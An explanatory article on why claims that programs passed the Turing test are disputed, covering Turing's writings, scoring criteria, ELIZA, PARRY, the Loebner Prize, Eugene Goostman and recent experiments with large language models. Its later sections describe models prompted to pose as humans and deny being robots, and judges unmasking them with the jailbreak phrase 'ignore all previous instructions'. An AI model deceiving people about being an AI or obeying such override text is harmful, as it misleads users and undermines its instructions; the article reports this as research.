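# Why claims to have passed the Turing test are disputed, and what this means for AI milestones

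## What did Turing propose, and what did he leave open?

In the Turing test, a judge using text alone tries to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician and codebreaker Alan Turing (1912–1954) described it in 1950 and called it the imitation game. Since the 1960s, people have repeatedly claimed that a program passed, and others have disputed each claim. Similar disputes have since arisen over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. The disputes over the Turing test stem from Turing's own writings, which are clear about the idea of the game but vague about much of what someone would need to know to run it.

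### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". Turing thought it absurd to rely on ordinary usage for these, because an opinion poll could then settle the question. Ordinary usage also made "thinking machine" close to a contradiction in terms. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, points out that a dictionary definition of the time contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. Turing therefore replaced the question with one about the outcome of a particular party game.

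The first version of the game involves no machine, only a man, a woman and a judge, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and communicates with them by typed messages so that their voices don't reveal who is who. At the end, the judge must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might reply that his longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, and her best course is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same thing.

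Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. He put this question in place of "Can machines think?". Read literally, this comparison requires two sets of games. Suppose judges are wrong in 40 of 100 games in which a man imitates a woman. A machine does as well as the man if judges are also wrong in about 40 of 100 games against it. The man's score sets the standard, so a machine can meet it even if judges identify the machine in most games.

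Turing thought the exchange was a good one because typed questions separate a person's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. Typed questions can also cover almost any subject. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the judge asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The respondent declines to write the sonnet ("I never could write poetry") and takes half a minute to add 34957 and 70764, giving 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Later in the paper, Turing explained that a machine programmed for the game would make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

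Turing conceded that the game is weighted against the machine. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but sounds nothing like a man. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a machine can't think. Copeland (2004), introducing a reprint of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, concludes that Turing offered a criterion for thinking rather than a definition, because success is arguably enough to show thought but isn't necessary for it. Philosophers still dispute whether success is enough.

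Turing was less clear about whom the machine must imitate. Some scholars hold that it must pose as a woman, because it replaces a man who was doing so. But eight pages later Turing has a man play the other contestant, and Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted a test of female impersonation. Gonçalves counts four line-ups in the paper, including one in which a computer imitates another machine. He argues that Turing varied them deliberately, as physicists vary the conditions of a thought experiment, and was not designing a laboratory protocol.

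Gonçalves also suggests a reason why Turing used a man and a woman in his game. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had belittled the mechanical tortoises of the day by saying that a real tortoise would find one a disappointing mate. Turing's game likewise compares an impostor with the real thing, but lets the judge rely only on words. This explanation is an inference, but a well-grounded one, because Turing owned a copy of Jefferson's lecture, marked it in pencil and argued with it by name in his paper.

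### The forecast

Organisers of actual tests have adopted a prediction that Turing made later in the paper, when he turned to his own beliefs. He expected that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play the game very well. After five minutes of questioning, an average judge would then have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling which player was which.

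A judge who is right at most 70% of the time is wrong at least 30% of the time. This is the source of the 30% criterion, the rule that a machine passes if judges take it for human at least 30% of the time. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, uses this criterion when it sets the task of building a system that "wins the imitation game at least 30% of the time". It also states that judges are right about 70% of the time when a man imitates a woman. If that were so, Turing's forecast and the comparison with the man would set the same threshold, but Turing gave no figure for the man.

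Many scholars deny that the sentence sets a pass mark. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, say that reading it as one misinterprets a prediction, and the text largely supports them. Turing introduced the sentence with "I believe", and a few lines later he defended conjectures, saying they suggest useful lines of research. He had already named his measure, the comparison with the man. The sentence also gives a memory size and a date alongside the duration and score. Nobody refuses to test a machine because it has the wrong amount of memory, so it is odd to treat the duration and score as rules.

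Turing's 30% figure is also a problem because a judge who is fooled 30% of the time can still often tell machine from human. Such a judge is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) rejects 30% as too low for this sort of reason and sets the threshold at 50%.

Gonçalves goes further and doubts that Turing ever meant the 30% figure as a measurement. Two sentences after the forecast, Turing wrote that he also believed people would, by the end of the century, speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves interprets the 30% as a round number Turing used to express this change in how people talk.

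That seems to go too far. Near the end of the paper, Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting for the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". So he did at least speak of someone checking the forecast. The forecast also contains the only duration and the only percentage that he attached to the game, so an organiser who wants numbers from the 1950 paper has to take them from there. Still, an experiment of that kind would confirm the forecast without showing that a machine thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats whether computers have reached the 70% level after five minutes as an empirical question, and whether a computer that reaches it has any intelligence as a conceptual one.

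### The jury of 1952

Turing changed the design of his test over time. In 1948, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he described a small chess experiment in which a player may find it hard to tell whether the opponent is a person or a program. He changed the game again after the 1950 version, in a radio discussion with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, which the BBC broadcast in January 1952 as *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*

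In this version, a jury replaces the single judge and questions one hidden partner at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times". The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing didn't specify a figure.

Turing proposed mixing real men in with the machines so that jurors couldn't be right every time just by answering "machine". He thought jurors might do this without proper consideration if they feared the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine.

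Turing added that the jurors "should not be expert about machines", which makes the machine's task somewhat easier. In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) explains that Turing wanted to challenge his critics' confidence that humans are superior to everything else in nature, and that the best way to do this was to show that an ordinary person could not pick out the machine.

Otherwise Turing set few limits on either side. Proudfoot writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that the jury may ask anything, and the machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. Turing said in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". That means 2052 at the earliest, whereas his 1950 forecast pointed to about 2000.

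Proudfoot concludes that Turing never predicted a pass around the turn of the century. The two dates are consistent if Turing had two levels of performance in mind, a modest one (misleading judges three times in ten after five minutes) and real success under free questioning. Or he may simply have grown more cautious. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a poor reception of the paper was already having that effect.

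Testers today use modified forms of both versions. In a three-party test, the judge talks with a machine and a human, called the foil, and must say which is human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks with one partner and must say whether it is a human or a machine.

### What a tester has to decide

Anyone who wants to run either version must make up the rest of the rules.

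- How long does a game last? Turing mentioned five minutes only in his forecast, and Temtsin and colleagues list later tests that ran from two minutes to 25. In a three-party test the judge has to divide the time between two conversations, so five minutes can mean two and a half with each partner.
- How many parties take part? A judge in a three-party test can put the same question to both partners and compare the answers, while a judge in a two-party test can only compare an answer with a general idea of how people write.
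- Who judges? Temtsin and colleagues, who ran their test at a university in New Zealand, followed Turing's remark about experts and kept out people from computer science and philosophy. Another tester might want the most skilled judges available.
- What do the judges know? Turing's judge knows that one of the partners is a machine, but he did not say how familiar the judge should be with such machines. Shieber (2004) reports an argument that experience changes the result, since people came to see easily through simple chatbots that would have convinced them 25 years earlier.
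- Who is the human foil? Proudfoot notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that the foil's age or command of the language makes the machine's task easier or harder. Next to a foil who writes broken English, a machine's clumsy sentence gives little away.

A tester must also decide what the machine may pretend to be. Turing's remark about tricks suggests broad freedom, which Proudfoot takes to include posing as a foreigner with a poor grasp of local culture. Gonçalves is much stricter, citing a lecture of about 1951 in which Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grows into a form its makers intended would be "a gross form of cheating". He infers that a machine specially prepared for the test is not a valid player, and that nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test. His inference is hard to reconcile with Turing's 1950 paper, where the machine is "programmed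 for playing the game" and makes arithmetic mistakes to confuse the judge.

This choice matters a lot in tests of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind today's chatbots, which are trained on large amounts of text to continue text. People steer an LLM with a prompt, a text that they give it to work from. A persona prompt tells the model which human character to play and how that character writes. Temtsin and colleagues, for example, told their model that it was a student in Christchurch and instructed it to answer in at most two sentences, make frequent grammatical errors, and deny being a robot if anyone asked. With a different prompt, the same model may play much better or much worse.

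Besides the 30% criterion, two other rules are used to score the test. Under the chance criterion, a machine passes if judges do no better than guessing, which is how Shieber states the test. Under the human-imitation criterion, it passes if judges do no better against it than against a man imitating a woman. Copeland defends this rule as Turing's own, and it has the best support in the 1950 paper, though it requires a second set of games with only human players.

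The same result can pass under one criterion and fail under another. Suppose judges mistake a machine for the human in 35 of 100 three-party games. The machine passes the 30% criterion but fails the chance criterion, because judges who were guessing would very rarely be right as often as 65 times. It passes the human-imitation criterion if men posing as women misled their judges in 30 of 100 games, but fails if they misled them in 55.

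Turing also did not specify how many games to play, writing only that one could use a number of judges and compile statistics. Shieber explains that a single game is worthless as evidence because a blind guess is right half the time. A judge who guesses in ten games will get seven or more right about 17% of the time, so ten games are too few to reliably distinguish a guessing judge from the one in Turing's forecast, who is right 70% of the time. Over a hundred games, a guessing judge would get seventy or more right less than 0.01% of the time.

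## Which programs were said to have passed before large language models?

Claims of a pass go back to ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. The main later claims before LLMs concerned PARRY (1972), the winner of the first Loebner Prize contest (1991), Cleverbot (2011) and Eugene Goostman (2014). These programs were very simple by today's standards, yet some convinced half the judges or more, in large part because of how the tests were run.

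### ELIZA

A user typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to a computer, and ELIZA typed a reply. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained every step to show readers there was no magic in it. The program scans the sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into pieces, and each template has rules for building a reply from them. For "It seems that you hate me", a template finds "you" and "me" and extracts the words between them. A rule then puts those words into a stock phrase, giving "What makes you think I hate you". The program would handle "admire" or "owe money to" the same way, because it has no information about what the words mean.

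Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" could trigger a reply. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who use the word often have someone particular in mind, so ELIZA asks who that is. The longest list of keywords he had tried contained only about 50, so many sentences contained none of them. ELIZA could then type a stock remark such as "Please go on" or return to something the user had said earlier, because it stored reworded copies of some sentences containing "my". In Weizenbaum's specimen conversation, the user mentions at the start that a boyfriend insisted on the visit. Much later the user types only "Bullies". ELIZA finds no keyword, so it retrieves the old sentence and asks whether this has anything to do with the boyfriend, which looks like insight.

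ELIZA could seem intelligent with so little because Weizenbaum gave it the role of a psychotherapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question and reads intelligence into it, rather than concluding that the therapist has never heard of boats.

Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he called this "a striking form of Turing's test". That remark is the whole basis for saying that ELIZA passed. He reported no score, did not include a human for comparison, and asked what experimental design would make the test more rigorous. He also denied that ELIZA understood anything. He thought the crucial test of understanding was whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything users typed.

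The tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program's output is now called the "ELIZA effect". It doesn't require mistaking the program for a person, since users who knew ELIZA was a program still responded to it emotionally. This disturbed Weizenbaum for the rest of his career. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, observed that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program, to keep the illusion going. A judge in Turing's game has the opposite aim, so ELIZA's success with its users is weak evidence of how it would do in the game. Researchers have recently used ELIZA as a control in tests of LLMs.

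### PARRY

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University built PARRY to simulate a paranoid patient. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes the program as classifying each message from the interviewer as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raises a variable for anger, a threat raises one for fear, and a third variable, for mistrust, rises with the other two. Benevolent or neutral messages lower all three. The program then chooses a prepared sentence to suit these levels, such as a hostile retort when anger is high. One version also simulated a delusion about the Mafia.

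In the first formal test, Colby, Hilf and colleagues had psychiatrists interview PARRY and real patients by teletype and rate how paranoid each one was (*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, 1971). They found a satisfactory resemblance between PARRY and the patients. However, they had not told the psychiatrists that a computer was involved, because judges who know this start asking questions designed to expose the machine. A member of the team also corrected the psychiatrists' typing errors before their messages reached PARRY.

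The second test came closer to Turing's. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a patient, again without knowing about the program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the machine. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Because psychiatrists might not know what a program looks like, they repeated this with 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both results are consistent with guessing, and Colby and Hilf concluded that experts could not tell the simulation from a patient.

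PARRY passed by the chance criterion, but the test was not the game Turing described. The interviewers did not know that a machine was involved, and the psychiatrists who did know could not ask questions. The samples were also small. With 41 replies, the margin of error runs from about 36% to 66%, so perhaps two-thirds of psychiatrists could have told the difference. Colby and Hilf themselves wrote that PARRY would fail if experts in both fields conducted the interviews.

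Their next experiment, reported in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973), undermined the result much further. They made a version of PARRY that gave its prepared replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. They sent transcripts to 200 psychiatrists, and only 34 of the 69 who replied correctly picked out the machine, so the random version had done as well as the normal version. Differences did appear when psychiatrists rated the transcripts on separate scales instead. For example, both versions scored worse than the patients on understanding language, and the random version showed more disordered thought than the normal one. Colby and Hilf concluded that "human or machine?" was too coarse a question to be much use to someone building a model.

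The choice of a paranoid patient explains a lot here, because people expect such a patient to evade questions and change the subject. A program that does so because it has failed to parse a sentence therefore doesn't give itself away. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) quotes Weizenbaum's parody of the experiment, in which he announced a perfect model of an autistic child who does not respond at all. The model ran on a typewriter with no computer attached.

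### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment with a doctorate in sociology, founded an annual contest after realising that anyone who wrote a program able to pass the test would have nowhere to prove it. The first contest took place in Boston on 8 November 1991. Ten members of the public judged six programs and two human foils. The organisers had planned to use four foils, but some rented computers failed. The resulting delay and the reporters' deadlines also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

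Zimmer (1992) explained in Discover magazine that no program of the time could handle open conversation, so the prize committee limited each program and each foil to a single topic. The committee also forbade judges to use "trickery or guile". Shieber, a referee, recalls a suggestion that judges should ask only what they might ask a stranger on an aeroplane. By that standard, a judge could reasonably ask about marmosets in the Washington zoo, but it would be odd to ask whether there were any dogs in Washington.

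Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges classed it as human. Its topic, "whimsical conversation", was really a style. The program used ELIZA's methods and often repeated the judge's own words in mangled form, but a judge could take nonsense for whimsy. Shieber admired this manoeuvre, which he named "PARRY's finesse", and thought Weintraub deserved to win. When Shieber asked him how he would unmask the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if it came back later, or asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both.

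The loss of two foils may have inflated the score as well. The organisers had told the judges that at least two of the partners were human. With only two foils left, a judge who mistook one for a computer had to label a computer as human to reach that minimum. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who organised the contest, replied that this could explain only two of the eight times that judges mistook one of the six programs for a human.

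Five judges out of ten is well above the 30% criterion, and Weintraub advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, demanded on its behalf that Weintraub stop making the claim and threatened a lawsuit. Weintraub apparently complied.

Shieber's main objection was to the prize itself. He argued that a technology prize works only when its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond what people can already do. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight met both conditions. Henry Kremer founded it in 1959, when engineers already understood the basic science, and a team won it in 1977. Shieber imagined a yearly flying prize founded in 1492. The first winner puts springs on his shoes, everyone else builds bigger springs, and 25 years later the organisers announce that flight has made little progress. He thought the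 Loebner Prize would reward tricks in the same way, while the research that mattered would produce nothing to show at an annual contest.

Loebner replied to Shieber that a guaranteed yearly prize gave entrants time for long-term work, and that weak early winners would encourage others to enter. He also defended the springs in Shieber's analogy, since work on them might have led people to understand stress and strain sooner. The results of the following decade favored Shieber's side of the argument. Weintraub won four of the first five contests, and ALICE, which chose its replies from a very long list of prepared answers, won in 2000, 2001 and 2004.

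Loebner accepted one criticism, that the contest should not limit conversation topics. It dropped the limits in 1995, and in a letter to Salon (2003) he called the old rule "horrible". He rejected Dennett's proposal that programs first pass a qualifying round, with tasks such as working out what a pronoun refers to, and Dennett then resigned. Dennett told Salon (*Artificial stupidity, Part 2*, 2003) that serious laboratories would not enter a contest whose rules were so undemanding that a hobbyist's program could win.

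Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, called the Loebner Prize "obnoxious and stupid" (Salon, 2003). He offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to stop, and Techdirt's *Artificial Stupidity* (2003) describes how this led to him being named a co-sponsor. Salon's writer suspected that researchers had a less noble reason to object, since they had promised conversing machines for decades without producing one. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Dennett's complaint about the rules.

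The Loebner Prize's yearly bronze medal went to the best program present, however poor, so winning it never meant passing the test. Loebner reserved a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that judges could not tell from a human by text. The gold medal carried $100,000 and required the program to handle images and sound too. Loebner (2001) said in an email that he thought Turing had intended a more general test than people recognised, and that he would have liked to include robotics. Nobody ever won either medal. Stern (2005), in *It's That Time of Year Again*, believed that no entrant had yet got beyond bronze. In open conversation, a program came closest to the 30% criterion in 2008, when Elbot fooled three of twelve judges. The last contest, in 2019, had no human participants to compare the programs with, and visitors knew that they were talking to programs.

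### Cleverbot

Cleverbot, by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, draws its replies from what people have typed in earlier conversations. A modified version took part in a test at Techniche, an Indian technology festival, in September 2011. Of 1,334 votes, 59.3% were for "human". This is the highest score among the early claims, but only 30 of the voters were judges. The rest were audience members, who had to rely on someone else's questions. Carpenter himself argued that a Turing test can only establish that a machine imitates intelligence.

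### Eugene Goostman

The best-known claim before LLMs concerned Eugene Goostman, a program that Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen began developing in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It simulates a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy from Odesa with a guinea pig and a gynaecologist father. Veselov said in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that they chose this age because the boy can claim to know anything, but nobody expects him to know everything. Judges also had a reason to overlook faulty English because the character was Ukrainian.

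The program had competed for years without much notice, coming second in the Loebner contests of 2005 and 2008. In June 2012 it won a larger contest, with 30 judges and five-minute conversations, at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked during the war. It scored 29%, just short of the 30% criterion.

Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor, organised another contest with the University of Reading at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Thirty judges each tested five programs, talking with a program and a human at the same time for five minutes per test. Ten of the judges (33%) took one of the programs, Goostman, for a human. The next day the University of Reading announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. It said the pass mark was fooling more than 30% of judges in five-minute conversations, though Turing had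 offered that figure only as a forecast.

Warwick expected people to object that other programs had already passed. He answered that his event had involved more simultaneous comparisons than any earlier one and that an outside expert had verified it. He also considered it crucial that "the conversations were unrestricted", because a true Turing test does not fix the questions or topics in advance. This is a fair reason to set aside Weintraub's 1991 result, since the judges had to stay on one topic and avoid trick questions. Cleverbot's higher score has to be challenged on other grounds, such as the role of the audience.

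Critics replied that the persona was itself a restriction. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' site, argued that a foreign 13-year-old would know less and that judges could put odd answers down to his poor English, which made the test easier to pass. The Reading judges could ask about anything, including the kind of revealing questions that the rules had prevented in 1991. But when Goostman dodged a question about politics or misread an idiom, they could not count this against it, because a real boy from Odesa might well do the same.

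The critics were right that Goostman's persona made the result weaker evidence, although it doesn't follow that its makers cheated. On Proudfoot's reading, Turing allowed for tricks, so the persona was a legitimate tactic. An organiser could have reduced the problem by using human foils who matched the persona, such as Ukrainian 13-year-olds writing in English. The judge would then have compared Goostman's evasions with a real child's answers. Shieber had made much the same complaint about whimsical conversation twenty years earlier, so the critics did not invent it to discredit the Reading result.

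Goostman was easy to expose with questions that a real Ukrainian teenager could answer. After the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and it put off answering and asked where he was from. It said a camel had somewhere between two and four legs, "maybe, three", and later gave the same number for an ant. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the constant misdirection becomes obvious, and even irritating, to anyone who understands how such programs work, and the 20 judges who weren't fooled may have noticed it too.

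The margin was also only one judge. If one more had identified Goostman as a program, it would have fooled nine out of 30, or exactly 30%, and the rule required more than 30%. Chance alone could easily account for the difference, since a program that fools a quarter of all judges in the long run will fool ten or more out of 30 about one time in five. For the same reason, the rise from 29% in 2012 to 33% in 2014 is no evidence that the program had improved.

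Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, was among the AI researchers who disputed the claim (Imperial College London, *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*). He said the claim devalued real AI research by making the AI of science fiction seem close at hand. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, usually an optimist about AI, also criticized it (Mols, 2014).

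### LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. LaMDA was an LLM, so the case falls at the very end of this period. Some journalists wrote that LaMDA had passed the Turing test. But Lemoine knew that it was a program, so he was not a judge trying to tell a machine from a human. His claim was about consciousness and was based on LaMDA's replies, and critics saw it as an example of the ELIZA effect rather than a pass.

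### Faults that recur

Short tests help weak programs because judges have no time to follow up an evasive answer. Elbot won its three votes when judges had five minutes to split between two conversation partners. The Loebner organisers allowed 25 minutes from 2010, and still no program won the silver medal.

Goostman was also one of many programs given a persona whose ignorance or confusion a judge would forgive. One program in the 1991 contest played a seven-year-old, and one judge took it for human. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes a rival of the 1997 Loebner winner that posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and using the internet to call for rescue. Designers kept choosing such characters because doing so was far easier than giving a program more knowledge.

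The published scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often judges recognised the humans. In 1991 three judges took Cynthia Clay, a human foil who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. One of them thought no human could know so much about him. Seven of the ten judges therefore rated Clay human, only two more than rated Weintraub's program human. At the 2003 Loebner contest, two judges rated each of the two foils "definitely a machine". Colby and colleagues had informally observed in 1971 that when a human joked around instead of answering seriously, ordinary judges could not distinguish him from a program with a poor grasp of language. Foils who behave oddly make a program's task much easier. Reading's announcement included Goostman's score but not how often its judges had mistaken the humans for machines.

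That announcement also shows the risks of organisers presenting a result through the press. It originally called Goostman a "supercomputer", and *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a version published by the news site Phys.org, repeats the word. The university later corrected it to "computer programme". Readers had only a percentage and a short list of conditions with which to judge the result. Forty years earlier, Colby and Hilf had given their readers much more, including sample transcripts, the number of judges who never replied, and the experiment with random answers that undercut their own claim.

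## What have experiments with large language models found?

Researchers who test LLMs have often recruited hundreds of people and, unlike most earlier organisers, have also reported how the human foils did. Their main finding is that judges often can't identify a recent LLM prompted to write like a casual young person. In the best-known study, judges picked one such model as the human, instead of the real person, in 73% of games. But when other researchers removed the time limit and tested an older model, judges identified it in 36 of 37 games.

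### The first two-party tests

The largest test was "Human or Not?", an online game launched in 2023 by AI21 Labs, a company that develops language models. More than 1.5 million people played it within a month. Each player chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or an LLM posing as a human, then guessed which it was. The paper *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reported that players were right in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against an LLM. The LLMs therefore passed for human about 40% of the time, above the 30% criterion.

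The test was loosely controlled, though. Players had 20 seconds to write each message and were both judge and foil, so they spent part of the two minutes trying to prove they were human. Some also pretended to be bots, as Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) point out in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*. The designers didn't include a weak program that attentive players should have spotted, so nobody could tell how hard the players were trying.

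Cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, dealt with these faults in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). They separated the roles of judge and foil, allowed five minutes per game and added ELIZA as the weak program. They recruited players through social media and analysed 4,730 games.

"Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?" tested 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and the results depended heavily on the prompt. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for human in 6% of games with the worst prompt, 21% with a prompt from the online game "Human or Not?", and 49.7% with the best. They took ELIZA for human in 22% of games, more than any version of the older GPT-3.5. They correctly identified humans in only 66% of games.

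Jones and Bergen's best prompt described a "young and kind of sassy" character who types in lower case, misspells words, is bad at maths and isn't really trying to convince anyone. The misspellings seem to have helped. When Jones and Bergen changed this prompt to ask for fewer errors, the score fell from 50% to 35%, though the 35% comes from only 57 games.

Visitors to a public website choose how many games to play, and the software had favoured the more successful prompts. Jones and Bergen (2024) therefore ran a controlled version, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 paid participants through the website Prolific and assigned each at random to be a foil or to question one kind of partner. Everyone played once. Judges took GPT-4 for human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real humans in 67%. The result for GPT-4 doesn't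 differ significantly from 50%, so Jones and Bergen concluded that the model had passed. They later reported 77% for the newer GPT-4o with a persona prompt.

GPT-3.5 did far better here than on the website, where it never got above 20%. Jones and Bergen had based its new prompt on the one that worked best for GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 had scored only 14% with that prompt on the website. The new judges may have been easier to fool.

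A machine can pass for human half the time and still be distinguishable from a human. These judges answered "human" for 67% of the humans and 54% of the GPT-4 games, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Scores in a two-party test also depend on how trusting or suspicious the judges are in general, which raises or lowers every partner's score. This tendency makes no difference in a three-party test, where the judge must choose which of two partners is human.

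### The three-party study

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, a preprint from March 2025 that the journal PNAS published in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as foil.

The judge saw a split screen, with a human on one side and a machine on the other. The judge wrote first in both conversations, nobody could send two messages in a row, and no message could exceed 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies so that they didn't arrive implausibly fast. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which partner was human, how confident they were and why. The final data covered 1,023 games. In a typical game, each conversation had about eight messages,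 about four of them from the judge.

Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. Both prompts explained the game, set the goal of convincing the judge and supplied recent news. One, the persona prompt, also described a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona and these models after trying five prompts and seven models. They used ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona as baselines.

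The table gives the win rates.

| Program | Students | Online participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona clearly beat the human foils in both groups. Careless judges can't explain this, because if they had been guessing, it would have won only about half the games. Its messages must have matched the judges' idea of a human better than the real humans' messages did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the foils might have done equally well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

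The evidence for LLaMa is weaker. With the persona, it won 65% of its games online but only 45% among students. Jones and Bergen treat 45% as a pass because it isn't significantly below 50%. But with 108 games, the true rate could be from about 36% to 55%, so the students may well have been better than chance at spotting it.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to show that the judges could recognise a weak program, and the judges did so in 77% of games. Rahimov and colleagues consider this rate far too low for a program from the 1960s and a sign of a poor set-up. They also object that judges earned no bonus for being right and kept switching between judging and being judged. Carelessness probably explains some of ELIZA's wins, but not all of them, since some judges said they picked ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

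### How much the persona matters

With a plain prompt instead of the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell by half, and neither it nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. With a persona, however, GPT-4o had passed for human in 77% of two-party games.

Jones and Bergen argue that the models' need for instructions doesn't invalidate the result, because someone has to write instructions for any program, including ELIZA, and an LLM without any would fail trivially by admitting that it was an AI. They concede that the models could not readily work out for themselves how to seem human. But Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that it is "relatively easy" to prompt the models to be indistinguishable from people.

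Temtsin and colleagues compare GPT-4 in the two-party test to Eugene Goostman, the 2014 chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old. They point out that GPT-4's prompt also described a childish character who knows little, and that judges may have made the same allowances for it. Their criticism seems fair, because a judge who talks to only one partner has no real teenager to compare that partner with.

The objection is weaker against the three-party study, at least among the students. The foils in the student games were 21 years old on average, close to the age of the persona, so judges could compare the model's slang and evasions with those of a real young person. GPT-4.5 still won 69% of these games. It won more often online, where the foils averaged 39. The students may have done better because the foils resembled the persona, or because they were better judges in general.

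### What judges asked, and which questions worked

Most judges in the three-party study treated the game as a chat. In 61% of games they made small talk about the partner's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the partner was human, and in 13% they tested whether the partner knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the game's interface. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

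The most successful judges hit random keys, typed nonsense words or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried these tactics, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may have been more skilful anyway. Weintraub had recommended typing gibberish to reveal that his own Loebner Prize winner was a program.

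Questions about the weather or human experiences helped judges least. Jones and Bergen think this is because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their face that models can easily imitate it. In their 2024 test, however, judges who asked about human experiences had been right 75% of the time, close to the 78% for questions about logic and maths. The models may have improved between the two studies, or comparing a model directly with a person may have changed which questions helped, since real people can also give dull answers about their experiences.

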